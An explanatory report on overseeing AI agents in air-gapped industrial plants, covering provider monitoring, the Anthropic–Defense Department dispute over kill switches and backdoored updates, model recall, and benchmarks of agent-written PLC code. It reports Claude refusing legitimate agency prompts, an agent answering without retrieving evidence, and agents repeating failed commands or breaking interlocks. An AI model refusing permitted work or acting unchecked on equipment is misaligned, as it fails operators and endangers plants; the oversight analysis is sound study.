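# Oversight of AI agents running air-gapped inside industrial plants

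## Industrial plants, air gaps and AI agents

Power stations, refineries, chemical works and factories depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Companies that sell automation to such plants now offer language models that run on the plant's own hardware. Such a model becomes an AI agent when it has tools and uses them to pursue a goal, choosing its own steps. If the plant's network has no link to the internet, the organisation that trained the model cannot see what people ask the model or what the model does.

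Such a system usually involves three parties: a provider, an industrial vendor and an operator. For example, NVIDIA, the provider, trained a small open model called Nemotron Nano. Rockwell Automation (2025), the industrial vendor, fine-tuned that model for its own software for designing factory controls. A manufacturer that buys the software and runs it on its own site is the operator. Each party knows different things about the model and has different powers over it.

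### From a valve to the control room

A bleed valve in a gas power plant shows how the equipment fits together. The valve lets some of the compressed air out of a gas turbine's compressor during starting and stopping to keep the flow stable. A sensor measures the valve's position and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to the actuator that moves the valve. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this circuit of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security.

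In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed, repeating cycle. Turbine controllers do the same job. They typically repeat their cycle every few tens of milliseconds, according to *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026). Fu and Gabriel both work for GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their controls.

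A supervisory system sits above the controllers. It collects readings from many controllers, sends them set points and displays the state of the process on screens in the control room, where staff watch for alarms and adjust settings. A database called the data historian stores the measurements.

In October 2025 the command to one bleed valve fell from 100 to 40, but the valve did not move and its measured position stayed near 97. Logic in the turbine controller that checks for this mismatch triggered a trip, an automatic protective shutdown. The rule is one line, (A+D)\*~B\*C, where + means OR, \* means AND and ~ means NOT. A signals that the valve is out of position, D keeps the fault signal on once it has appeared, and B and C are two other machine conditions. A single turbine controller contains 28,189 blocks of logic, most of them wired to others, and an engineer can spend hours tracing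 a trip back through them. Fu and Gabriel built their assistant to do this tracing.

The bleed-valve rule runs in the turbine controller alongside the ordinary control logic. A safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from that logic and typically has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. On a chemical reactor, an SIS with a separate pressure sensor can cut off the feed even if the PLC that normally regulates the feed has failed. NIST notes that designers used to keep the SIS physically separate from the rest of the control system, but some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device. Standards such as IEC 61508 define grades that limit how often a safety function may fail.

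### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly sort all this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which runs from the physical process up to the company's offices.

| Level | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | The position sensor on the bleed valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The turbine controller, or a PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one unit or line | The control-room screen for the turbine |
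| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The data historian |
| 4 | Business systems of the site | Software that schedules maintenance crews |
| 5 | The company-wide network | Head-office email |

The levels classify equipment by its purpose, and a plant can follow the model faithfully and still have a path from level 5 down to level 0. The devices between levels separate them. NIST recommends firewalls that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot directly reach a controller at level 1.

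The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use the model in their joint guidance on AI in OT to show where different kinds of AI tend to run. Levels 0 to 3 mostly have predictive models, such as those that forecast when a machine will need repair. The agencies write that language models typically belong to levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from lower levels. The GE Vernova assistant already departs from this pattern by reading directly from the alarm server and the historian, at levels 2 and 3. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

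### What counts as an air gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, where data crosses "only manually, under human control". Its example is a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room.

On this definition, an air gap lies between two particular systems, so calling a plant air-gapped doesn't specify what it is separated from. An SIS may be air-gapped from the control system in the next cabinet. A whole control network may be air-gapped from the internet while all the machines inside it communicate freely with each other. For oversight of an agent, the gap that matters is between the agent's server and all outside networks. Under this definition, the server is still air-gapped if someone brings in a new model or takes out a log file on a USB drive.

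People often use "air gap" more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones. TechTarget's *air gapping* also includes a logical type, in which only encryption or access rules separate systems on the same network. This is not an air gap by Shirey's definition, because the systems share a network.

A fully air-gapped site has no cable or radio link to an outside network, so people carry all data in and out on physical devices. Other sites are one-way connected through a unidirectional gateway, or data diode, which is hardware that passes data in only one direction. If it points outward, the plant can stream readings or logs to head office, but nobody outside can send a command back. A firewall that permits only outgoing connections is weaker, because outside machines can reply over any connection that a machine inside has opened. According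 to NIST, plants vary considerably in how strictly they control outgoing traffic.

An on-premises server that can reach the internet is not air-gapped, though sales material can make the two arrangements sound similar. Google Distributed Cloud connected, for example, runs Google's Gemini models on "Google-connected hardware" inside the customer's network. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the models answer requests locally and the customer's data stays on the premises. The data may well stay there, but the hardware still has an outside connection.

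Vendors use different terms for disconnected systems. The air-gapped version of the same Google product comes close to Shirey's definition. It needs no connection to Google's cloud, and staff download the software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and verify that the files have not changed. Microsoft (2026) offers large models for "fully disconnected" customers. It also has an "intermittently connected" mode, which is not an air gap, although a link that opens once a week could still deliver a week of logs. Siemens (2026) uses "air-gapped" for systems physically isolated from external networks, and in April 2026 it aimed to release certified security functions for such systems in the second half of the year.

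Rockwell Automation advertises its model for "air-gapped deployments" and "offline operation" but defines neither term. Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor*, an assistant for power-plant control systems, has "local" models so that customers don't have to expose sensitive data to a public cloud. "Local" describes where the model runs, and would apply equally on a site with an internet connection. Most of these labels describe what a product can do without an outside connection, but whether a site has one depends on how the operator has wired it. Even Fu and Gabriel, who describe their two power plants as air-gapped in their paper's title, explain the condition mainly as a site policy that stops data from leaving.

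### What an on-premises agent consists of

The provider's part is the weights, the file of numbers that training produced. In their tests, Fu and Gabriel used a model from Alibaba's Qwen series with 35 billion of these numbers. At one byte each, they take up about 35 gigabytes, which fits comfortably on one machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who has the file can run the model without contacting Alibaba.

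An inference server is the program that loads the weights and turns each request into an answer. It receives requests over the plant's internal network, so every prompt and output passes through it.

Tools are functions that ordinary software runs when the model's output calls for them, such as a database query, a look-up in the historian or, in principle, a change to a set point. Tools turn a model into an agent, though how much the model gets to choose varies widely. An early version of the GE Vernova assistant let the model pick its tools and decide when to stop, and it made between 0 and 31 database calls per question. In the version now at the two plants, fixed software chooses the steps, while the model helps to classify questions that simple rules cannot and explains the results. By the definition above, only the early version was an agent. Much of what industry calls an agent also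 falls outside that definition. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *Industrial Agentic AI* that industrial applications are still at an early stage and often follow predefined workflows.

The agent also needs plant documents, because no two plants have the same configuration and the model's weights don't describe a given site's turbine. Software searches the site's manuals, maintenance records, alarm histories and control logic, and inserts the relevant parts into the prompt. At one of the GE Vernova sites, the material is a map of 221,406 linked items that software builds from the configuration files of seven controllers. The map has to be rebuilt when the configuration changes, or the agent's answers will describe the old configuration.

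The last part is permissions, the accounts and network rules that determine what the tools can reach. The GE Vernova assistant can read from the alarm server and the historian but cannot write to the control system. The same weights could move valves if they had different permissions and a tool to use them. The industrial vendor and the operator decide every part except the weights, and they can change those parts without the provider knowing.

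Although better models are available over the internet, the two power plants used local ones because site policy on data ruled out cloud models. Another reason to run a model locally is to protect trade secrets, since process settings can show a competitor how a company makes its product. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use a central store of operational data to plan more precise damage. Plants also want to avoid depending on a network link. Many run continuously, and NIST treats unexpected outages of control systems as unacceptable and says planned ones need days or weeks of notice. An assistant that fails whenever the internet connection does would suit them poorly, especially during an emergency.

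Response time, which Rockwell Automation also cites, seems a weaker reason to run language models on site. The GE Vernova design took a median of 4.8 seconds to answer a question on local hardware, and a round trip to a distant data centre might add a tenth of a second. Distance matters far more for software that has to keep pace with a controller's cycle of tens of milliseconds, but a language model that needs several seconds is too slow for that wherever it runs.

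The rules that keep data inside a plant also prevent outsiders from seeing evidence of how an agent behaves there. GE Vernova built its assistant and supplied it to the two sites, but Fu and Gabriel report no measurements of whether control-room staff now respond faster, because site policies prohibit sharing usage data outside the plants. The developers of the underlying model are even further removed, since they have no part in running the plants and cannot see what happens inside them. This raises the question of who monitors the agent when its maker cannot.

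## What an AI provider can see, and what is lost when it sees nothing

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. This gives the provider visibility, meaning that it can see prompts, outputs and actions while the model is in use, though a contract may limit what the provider keeps and who may read it.

With an agent, the provider also sees the tool calls and their results, because each call is part of the model's output and its result comes back in the next prompt. A provider hosting an agent for a power plant could see that the agent asked for a valve position and got 97, but it could not check the valve itself. It would learn what the control-room staff did next only if someone typed it in.

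### What a provider does for a hosted model

A lawsuit between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense produced a direct comparison between a provider's commercial service and a version the provider cannot see. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful in real time, and sometimes intervene. Users agree to a usage policy that rules out certain applications.

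Detection matters partly because the provider can then act. If it has kept the surrounding requests, it can investigate whether a suspicious prompt came from a safety engineer or from someone planning an attack. It can suspend the account, which ends the customer's access because the customer never held the weights. It can also correct a filter, or replace or withdraw a model on its servers, and the change reaches every customer at once.

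Some of these corrections fix the provider's own mistakes. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. At an isolated plant, someone would have to report the refusals to the outside, and someone would then have to carry in a fix.

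A hosted provider can also learn from patterns across customers. Suppose a model confuses two units of pressure once in every 10,000 questions, and a plant asks it 20 questions a day. That plant would meet the error about once in 500 days and might take it for a typing mistake. A provider serving 200 such plants would have a new case on its servers about every two and a half days. Errors are hard to spot when the answers read well, so the provider would probably still depend on plants to report them. But it could link reports from different plants, which no single plant could do.

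### Four arrangements compared

The table below follows from where the model runs and who holds the weights. Individual contracts can change some of the entries.

| Function | Hosted | On-premises, connected | Closed weights, isolated site | Open weights, isolated site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to behave well | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, but others can retrain it |
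| Screening prompts and answers | Provider | Local software; provider only if the site sends it data | Local software only | Local software, if someone adds it |
| Investigating misuse | Provider, from its own logs | Operator; provider if it receives logs | Operator | Operator |
| Cutting off a user | Provider closes the account | Operator; provider if the software needs its online approval | Operator | Operator |
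| Replacing a faulty model | Provider, for everyone at once | Provider sends a new version over the link | Provider supplies it, staff carry it in | Staff or vendor fetch it and carry it in |
| Withdrawing a model | Provider stops running it | Depends on the product's design | Provider can only ask | Provider can only publish a notice |
| Learning across customers | Provider | Partly, from whatever sites send | Only from reports people carry out | Only from reports people choose to send |

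A connection alone does not let a provider see much, because the provider receives only what the software sends. The connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, for example, keeps the customer's data on site.

Gemini on the air-gapped version of the same product is a closed-weight model at an isolated site. Google has a contract with the customer, who has an interest in the next version, so Google has some influence and probably knows whom to warn. Anyone can download open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the provider may never learn which plants run them. An industrial vendor may also have retrained the model, as Rockwell Automation did with Nemotron Nano, in which case the provider's safety tests were run on a somewhat different model from the one in the plant.

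Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security users, shows that some screening can continue even when the provider cannot see what the model is doing. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the program cannot block an answer or change the model's behaviour, so someone on the customer's side has to read the scores and act on them.

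### Does isolation remove a safeguard?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Models sometimes behave badly despite their training, so a further check is worth having.
2. On a hosted service, the provider's monitoring is such a check.
3. The check stops working when the provider cannot see the model.
4. Nobody at the plant puts an equivalent check in its place.

If all four hold, an agent in an isolated plant has one safeguard fewer than the same agent on a hosted service.

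Models sometimes misbehave despite their training, and neither side in the lawsuit disputed this. The California court recorded that models, including Claude, can give answers that diverge from their developers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little human supervision. An agent on a plant's night shift would probably work under those conditions.

The value of the provider's monitoring is harder to establish, because the court record shows that Anthropic's real-time safeguards exist but gives no figures for how much harm they prevent. The safeguards also screen for activity that Anthropic considers harmful, mostly misuse. Plant operators have at least as much reason to worry about unintentional errors, which a filter for weapons or hacking would miss. For example, an agent might clearly and confidently blame the wrong valve for a shutdown.

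This supports the common objection that much provider screening targets misuse that matters little in a plant. Screening can also block legitimate work. If a commercial model refused legitimate requests from a public health agency, it might well refuse a chemical works that routinely asks about toxic gases or explosive mixtures. But a contractor with a grudge, or an intruder who has reached the server, could ask the agent how to defeat a protective shutdown. A provider might notice such a request, especially if it had seen similar ones from other accounts. Provider monitoring is therefore less useful in a plant, but it still has some value.

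Screening software can still run inside an isolated plant, as the risk scores on Claude Gov show. But no one outside can review the agent's activity, and the provider can't cut off a user remotely or compare the plant with other customers.

When an AI provider sees nothing, organizations vary widely in whether anyone inside replaces the provider's checks. Before the Defense Department puts a new Claude model into use, the department and outside cloud companies test its security and compare its answers to realistic prompts with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The department had plenty of specialists and an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, but a small water utility may have nobody who could do the same work. Even the company that built an assistant can lack information about how it is used, as GE Vernova does about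 daily use at its two plants.

A plant's defenders can reply that its staff know its hazards better than any provider does. This is surely true of the process, and the GE Vernova project is a small example. Fu and Gabriel first had a vision model reconstruct a turbine's control logic from a 6,979-page printout, with poor results. Controls engineers then told them that the engineering software could export the same structure directly, which is advice that outside monitoring would not have produced.

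But knowing the process is different from knowing the model. In a January 2026 email to the Defense Department, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's proposed limits on Claude came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not a challenge to the department's expertise in running operations. He was arguing for Anthropic's own contract terms, but the distinction holds in a plant too. A process engineer knows what happens if the feed valve sticks open, while the provider is more likely to know that a model tends to invent a reading when a database query returns nothing. Isolation makes it harder to combine their knowledge.

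An isolated plant seems to lose some protection against deliberate misuse and most of the benefit of other plants' experience. It loses less protection against everyday errors, because hosted monitoring would probably have missed most of them.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and a provider's reach

A more awkward objection is that a provider that can watch a model and switch it off can also interfere with the plant, as can anyone who breaks into the provider's systems or can give it orders. The Defense Department made a version of this argument about Claude in 2026, and two courts examined it.

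The department had used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

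In a four-page memo giving the reasons, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of military operations, and that the model might contain hidden "biases or backdoors". Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in a declaration that the company hands the model over to the department or a main contractor and, once the model is in use, cannot see the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The weights do not change by themselves, so to change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model and the customer has to install it. Anthropic repeated the point to the federal appeals court in Washington in April, writing that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

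Ramasamy works for the company with the most to gain from this account. But the government offered the California court no evidence against it, and the government's own argument changed. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that live access was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense). They argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

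The two courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not at open disagreement over a contract. She also observed that many suppliers of defence software could hide unwanted functions in an update.

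The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, applying a broader law passed in 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read that law to cover "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever the motive. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, criticises how little the majority required. It reports that the court took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier that openly builds limits into its product can fall under the law.

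Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", the judges wrote, so the majority could reach its result without relying on a kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had raised this at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports his remark that AI would change completely within three months. Katsas later wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The fear had some basis in experience, since the court found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government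 users requested, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, and thought it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the two courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic, while the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

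Both disputes may continue. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. For now, only the designation under the 2018 law stands.

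The facts before both courts matter more here than the legal outcome. Isolation removed Anthropic's live access, so it couldn't see what the department was doing and had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions. A plant is not a military network, but the operator of an isolated plant faces the same tradeoff. The provider can't shut off the plant's agent during an emergency, but it also can't stop the agent from doing something dangerous.

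The provider can still influence the agent through the model file. Whatever the provider trained into the weights, including refusals that make no sense in a chemical works, stays until somebody replaces the file. Each replacement gives the provider, or someone who has tampered with the file on its way, another chance to change how the agent behaves. An operator can prevent these changes by never updating. That would be hard for an army that wants the newest model every few months, but much easier for a plant that keeps its controllers for a decade or more and wants its assistant to do the same job each year. However, the plant would also keep every fault in the old model, including those discovered after installation.

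A provider can also have a say without technical access. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two restrictions. An operator should check the contract for such conditions, because they won't appear in a network diagram.

### Recalling a model that nobody outside can reach

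In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored them on 1 July, less than three weeks later. When the provider runs the model, withdrawing it requires only that the provider obey the order.

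The government's break with Anthropic earlier that year gives some idea of how much slower removal can be when a model is built into the customer's systems. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude on 27 February, the federal personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury's systems no longer offered the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks, which work only because the model runs outside the department's network. The Defense Department gave its units up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The comparison is rough, since the department also used Claude for work it couldn't easily drop. But the department wanted the model gone and had full authority over its own networks, while a provider trying to recall a model from someone else's plant lacks that authority and can't count on the customer's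 cooperation.

To recall a model from an isolated plant, the provider would first have to message a person. The operator would then have to agree, and staff would have to find and remove every copy of the weights, including those on backup disks and spare servers, and tell the provider when they had finished. The provider could hardly verify this, because a file's absence from one server doesn't rule out a copy elsewhere.

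An operator's cooperation with a recall depends on the reason for it. An operator who hears that a model misreads pressure units has good reason to act, and may only need to switch off one tool until a corrected version arrives. If a government orders a withdrawal for reasons unrelated to the plant, the operator may see no benefit in losing a working system. Removal can also be risky. Engineers could go back to tracing shutdowns by hand if the GE Vernova assistant were suddenly removed. But if an agent had taken over part of running the process, the operator would want to remove it during a planned stop, with staff ready to do the work themselves.

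A provider of closed weights could partly solve this with an expiry date. The software would refuse to run the model after, say, six months unless someone carried in a new licence key, so the provider could recall the model by not issuing the next key. This works without a connection, but it gives the provider a delayed version of the kill switch that the Pentagon feared, and a key could expire during an emergency. It wouldn't work for open weights, because anyone can run the file with other software that doesn't check for a key.

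The industrial vendor is probably best placed to organise a recall, because it knows which plants bought its product and which model the product contains, and its service engineers may already visit those plants. If an operator downloaded an open model and set it up without a vendor, the plant may not be on any list of users, and the recall would depend on someone at the plant reading the provider's announcements.

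## How much authority plants give AI agents

An agent's authority is what it can change in a plant without a person making a further decision. The plant's operator sets this authority through permissions. At the lowest level, an agent only advises staff. At the next level, it writes control code or settings, such as an alarm limit, for someone to install. At the highest level, it sends commands to equipment.

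In the case of the bleed valve that tripped a gas turbine in October 2025, an advising agent might tell an engineer that the valve had stuck. A writing agent might draft a new version of the rule that compares the valve's position with its command, for an engineer to load into the controller. An acting agent might command the valve to move again.

An agent's mistakes reach the equipment differently at each level of authority. Bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it, so staff need to be able to check it against the evidence. Bad code does no harm until an engineer installs it, and the plant can test it first. Once installed, it runs many times a second and keeps running even after the plant switches off the agent that wrote it. A bad command can take effect before anyone reads it, when reviewing a log the next morning would be too late, so the plant needs limits on what any command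 can do and a way to stop the agent quickly.

Ren and colleagues rank industrial agents by capability instead, in five levels that run from assistants that retrieve documents to systems that improve themselves. A more capable agent doesn't necessarily have more authority, since a very capable model with read-only accounts can only advise, while a poor one with the right password can move a valve. An agent can also have different authority over different things. For example, it might read the whole data historian but adjust only one fan. Staff can raise an agent's authority without changing its permissions. If engineers install whatever it writes without reading it, the agent is in effect acting on the process.

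### Advice at two gas power plants

GE Vernova's read-only assistant, which Fu and Gabriel described in November 2026, only advises staff who are investigating trips and alarms.

Software first sorts each question into one of eight types, such as what produces a given signal or what lies upstream of an alarm, with the model's help if necessary. If a question fits none of the types, the assistant declines to answer. Software then looks up the equipment named in the question. One block name, RUNG_1, occurs in more than 150 places in a single turbine controller, so the assistant asks which one the user means. Fixed code then retrieves the relevant part of the plant's map of control logic. It follows connections for at most 10 steps, returns at most 150 items and records whether a limit cut the result short. The model explains the result in words only after the code has retrieved it.

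The user sees the retrieved map alongside the explanation, and the model cannot alter the map. This matters because the explanation can be wrong even when the map is right, as is probably the case in the published answer about the bleed-valve alarm. That answer gives the rule correctly but calls one input, L14HT, a "high-temperature condition" and describes signals such as TNK14HR1 as tank indicators. In the standard numbering of power-system devices, 14 stands for an underspeed device, so these are more likely to be speed signals and speed settings. An experienced turbine engineer would probably notice the error, but someone new to the control room might look for overheated equipment.

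Fu and Gabriel initially gave models much more to do. In their first prototype, the vision model that read the 6,979-page printout had to list every block, signal, connection and equation. Its connection precision was 0.51, so only about half of the connections it reported matched the controller's own records. They could not measure how many real connections it had missed. Results from individual pages had looked plausible enough to suggest that the method would work. The model got 75% of equations exactly right on a sample of 100 pages, but only 36% over the whole document.

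About 65% of the pages were not diagrams, and the model extracted spurious items from them. It also lost connections between pages. The later software treated the extracted map as correct, so these errors affected every answer. The job took 3.1 hours on four data-centre chips, while the structured export that the controls engineers then pointed out loads in under 10 seconds.

The second prototype was the early agent that planned its own database searches. Fu and Gabriel compared it with the fixed query plans that replaced it, running each of 40 questions three times. Both versions used the same model, map and instructions for writing answers, so the main difference was whether the model or fixed software planned the search. The tokens in the table below are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

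| Measure | Free tool-calling agent | Fixed query plans |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctness | 85% | 94% |
| Median time to answer | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Mean tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Mean database calls per question | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Overlap of retrieved items between runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The overlap is the number of items both runs retrieved, divided by the number either run retrieved. If two runs return eight items each and share six, the overlap is 0.6. An engineer who repeats a colleague's question after a trip might therefore see quite different evidence, which makes a wrong answer hard to investigate. The free agent also sometimes answered without looking anything up.

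This is a good argument against giving an agent discretion it doesn't need, even when it can only advise. It doesn't apply to open-ended problems, for which Fu and Gabriel still consider agents appropriate because nobody can write the plans in advance.

The scores call for some caution. All 40 questions came from templates and concerned the surroundings of one alarm, in one vendor's control format. Language models wrote the reference answers and graded the results, without independent human review. Fu and Gabriel use the grades to compare designs, not to estimate accuracy in the field. The only real incident they report is the bleed-valve trip, which they replayed afterwards. The assistant found the conditions that could have caused the trip, and a separate tool confirmed from the historian's records that the valve had not moved.

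For an advisory system, the most important number is probably how often staff act on a wrong answer. Only the plants can measure this, because usage data stays on site.

People can still rely too much on an assistant that has read-only access. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

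### Code that someone else installs

On 3 December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration of "secure, fully offline agentic AI" with NVIDIA. *Rockwell & Nvidia unveil offline AI agents for factories* (Sugue, 2026) describes an agent that writes PLC code on a device inside the plant, such as an industrial PC with a graphics chip. The agent uses a fine-tuned Nemotron model and works alongside Studio 5000 Logix Designer, Rockwell's software for programming controllers. Rockwell's FactoryTalk Conductor manages the agents.

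The agent runs inside OpenShell, software from NVIDIA's toolkit that isolates each agent and controls which files, networks, credentials and systems it can reach. OpenShell denies access by default, so the agent gets only what an approved task needs. It can block other access attempts and log them for review. According to Sugue, these controls are harder to bypass because they sit outside the agent. A blocked network connection stays blocked even if the model ignores the rules in its prompt.

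OpenShell enforces these limits locally, so it should suit an isolated plant, although somebody there would have to read the log. Access controls don't check whether the code is correct, so an agent could comply with all of them and still write a program that starts a pump against a closed valve.

This was a vendor's demonstration, and Sugue doesn't mention any customers using the system or give figures for how often the code worked. FactoryTalk Conductor should go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026).

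Two university-led benchmarks from October 2026 give a better idea of how good AI-written PLC code is, though neither tested Rockwell's model. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran programs in a simulated plant that responds to them. One program told a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. If the gripper was slow, the lift rose without the workpiece, a fault that checking the commands alone would have missed because they were in the right order.

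Six models wrote programs for 100 tasks, and the researchers ran each program under several conditions, such as slower equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases, which involve a single function, and did equally well when one job combined several functions. When separate jobs had to share equipment, it completed only 25%. In these hard cases, its programs broke safety rules in 65% of the runs that involved controlling movement and 32% of those that involved handling materials. Typical violations were prohibited movements and running equipment without its interlock, a condition that must hold before a machine may operate.

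In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written programs with reference programs after every PLC cycle. Across eight models and 301 tasks, 84% of the programs compiled into runnable form, but only 72% behaved like the reference. When the models wrote code directly, without extra checking, the pass rate fell from 87% on the shortest tasks to 49% on the longest.

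The results also show how easily a reviewer can miss a fault. In one program, the outputs were wrong for two cycles before a reset hid the mistake. Of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final outputs would have passed 98, and checking every fifth cycle would have passed 34. Two cycles may last less than a tenth of a second, but a brief wrong output can start a motor.

The two teams got different results when they added automatic checks. Chen and colleagues had a model write several versions of each program, repair those that didn't compile and choose one using tests it had written beforehand. This raised the pass rate from 75% to 83%. Kim and colleagues tried four other methods of generating and verifying code and found no consistent improvement in the simulated plant.

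A possible explanation is that a model's own tests catch slips in the code but not a misunderstanding of the equipment. In one of the four methods, the program and its checks both required a receiver to confirm that it held the workpiece before the gripper could let go. The program passed its checks but then waited forever, because the receiver could confirm its hold only after the gripper had let go.

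These scores probably understate what a current agent can do. The models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had one attempt at each program, with no chance to test and revise it. Newer models would probably also do better. But an isolated plant uses whichever model staff last carried in, which has to fit the plant's hardware. Qwen3.5-Plus, from the same series as the GE Vernova model, completed fewer than 2% of the hard cases.

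The engineer who installs such code therefore needs to understand the equipment as well as the programming language, and should ideally run the code in a simulation first. A plant that buys an agent because it is short of PLC programmers may have nobody qualified to do this.

### Agents that run the equipment

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) let agents run a simulated factory. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, modelled it on a real demonstration line. Six machines around a hexagonal conveyor make a plate with five wooden blocks on it. The agents call functions that move a plate, insert a block or inspect the result. The agents used Google's open Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters, running on one workstation graphics card that an isolated plant could install.

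Separate software limited what the agents could do. It tracked every plate, added the plates' positions to each prompt, and hid any function that was physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a plate before loading it.

The team compared a single agent that controlled everything, a coordinator that gave orders to an agent at each machine, and machine agents that passed work directly to one another. Each arrangement attempted each of nine challenges ten times. On the six more routine challenges, 179 of the 180 runs succeeded. The other three challenges contained faults that no alarm reported.

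| Hidden fault | Coordinator | Machine agents only | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assembly machine holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| An assembly machine reports success but places nothing | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The conveyor reports success but the plate stays put | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| All nine challenges | 87% | 93% | 93% |

On the hidden faults alone, the success rate was 63% with a coordinator and 80% with the other two arrangements. These cases matter most because an ordinary program can handle routine orders.

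When defective blocks caused the coordinator to fail, it had kept sending plates between assembly and inspection without trying the other assembly machine. Those runs timed out after about 17 minutes on average. The single agent always switched machines, but when the conveyor stuck, it often repeated the same attempts until time ran out. Such repetition only wastes time with wooden blocks, but sending the same command dozens of times to a pump or furnace could damage it.

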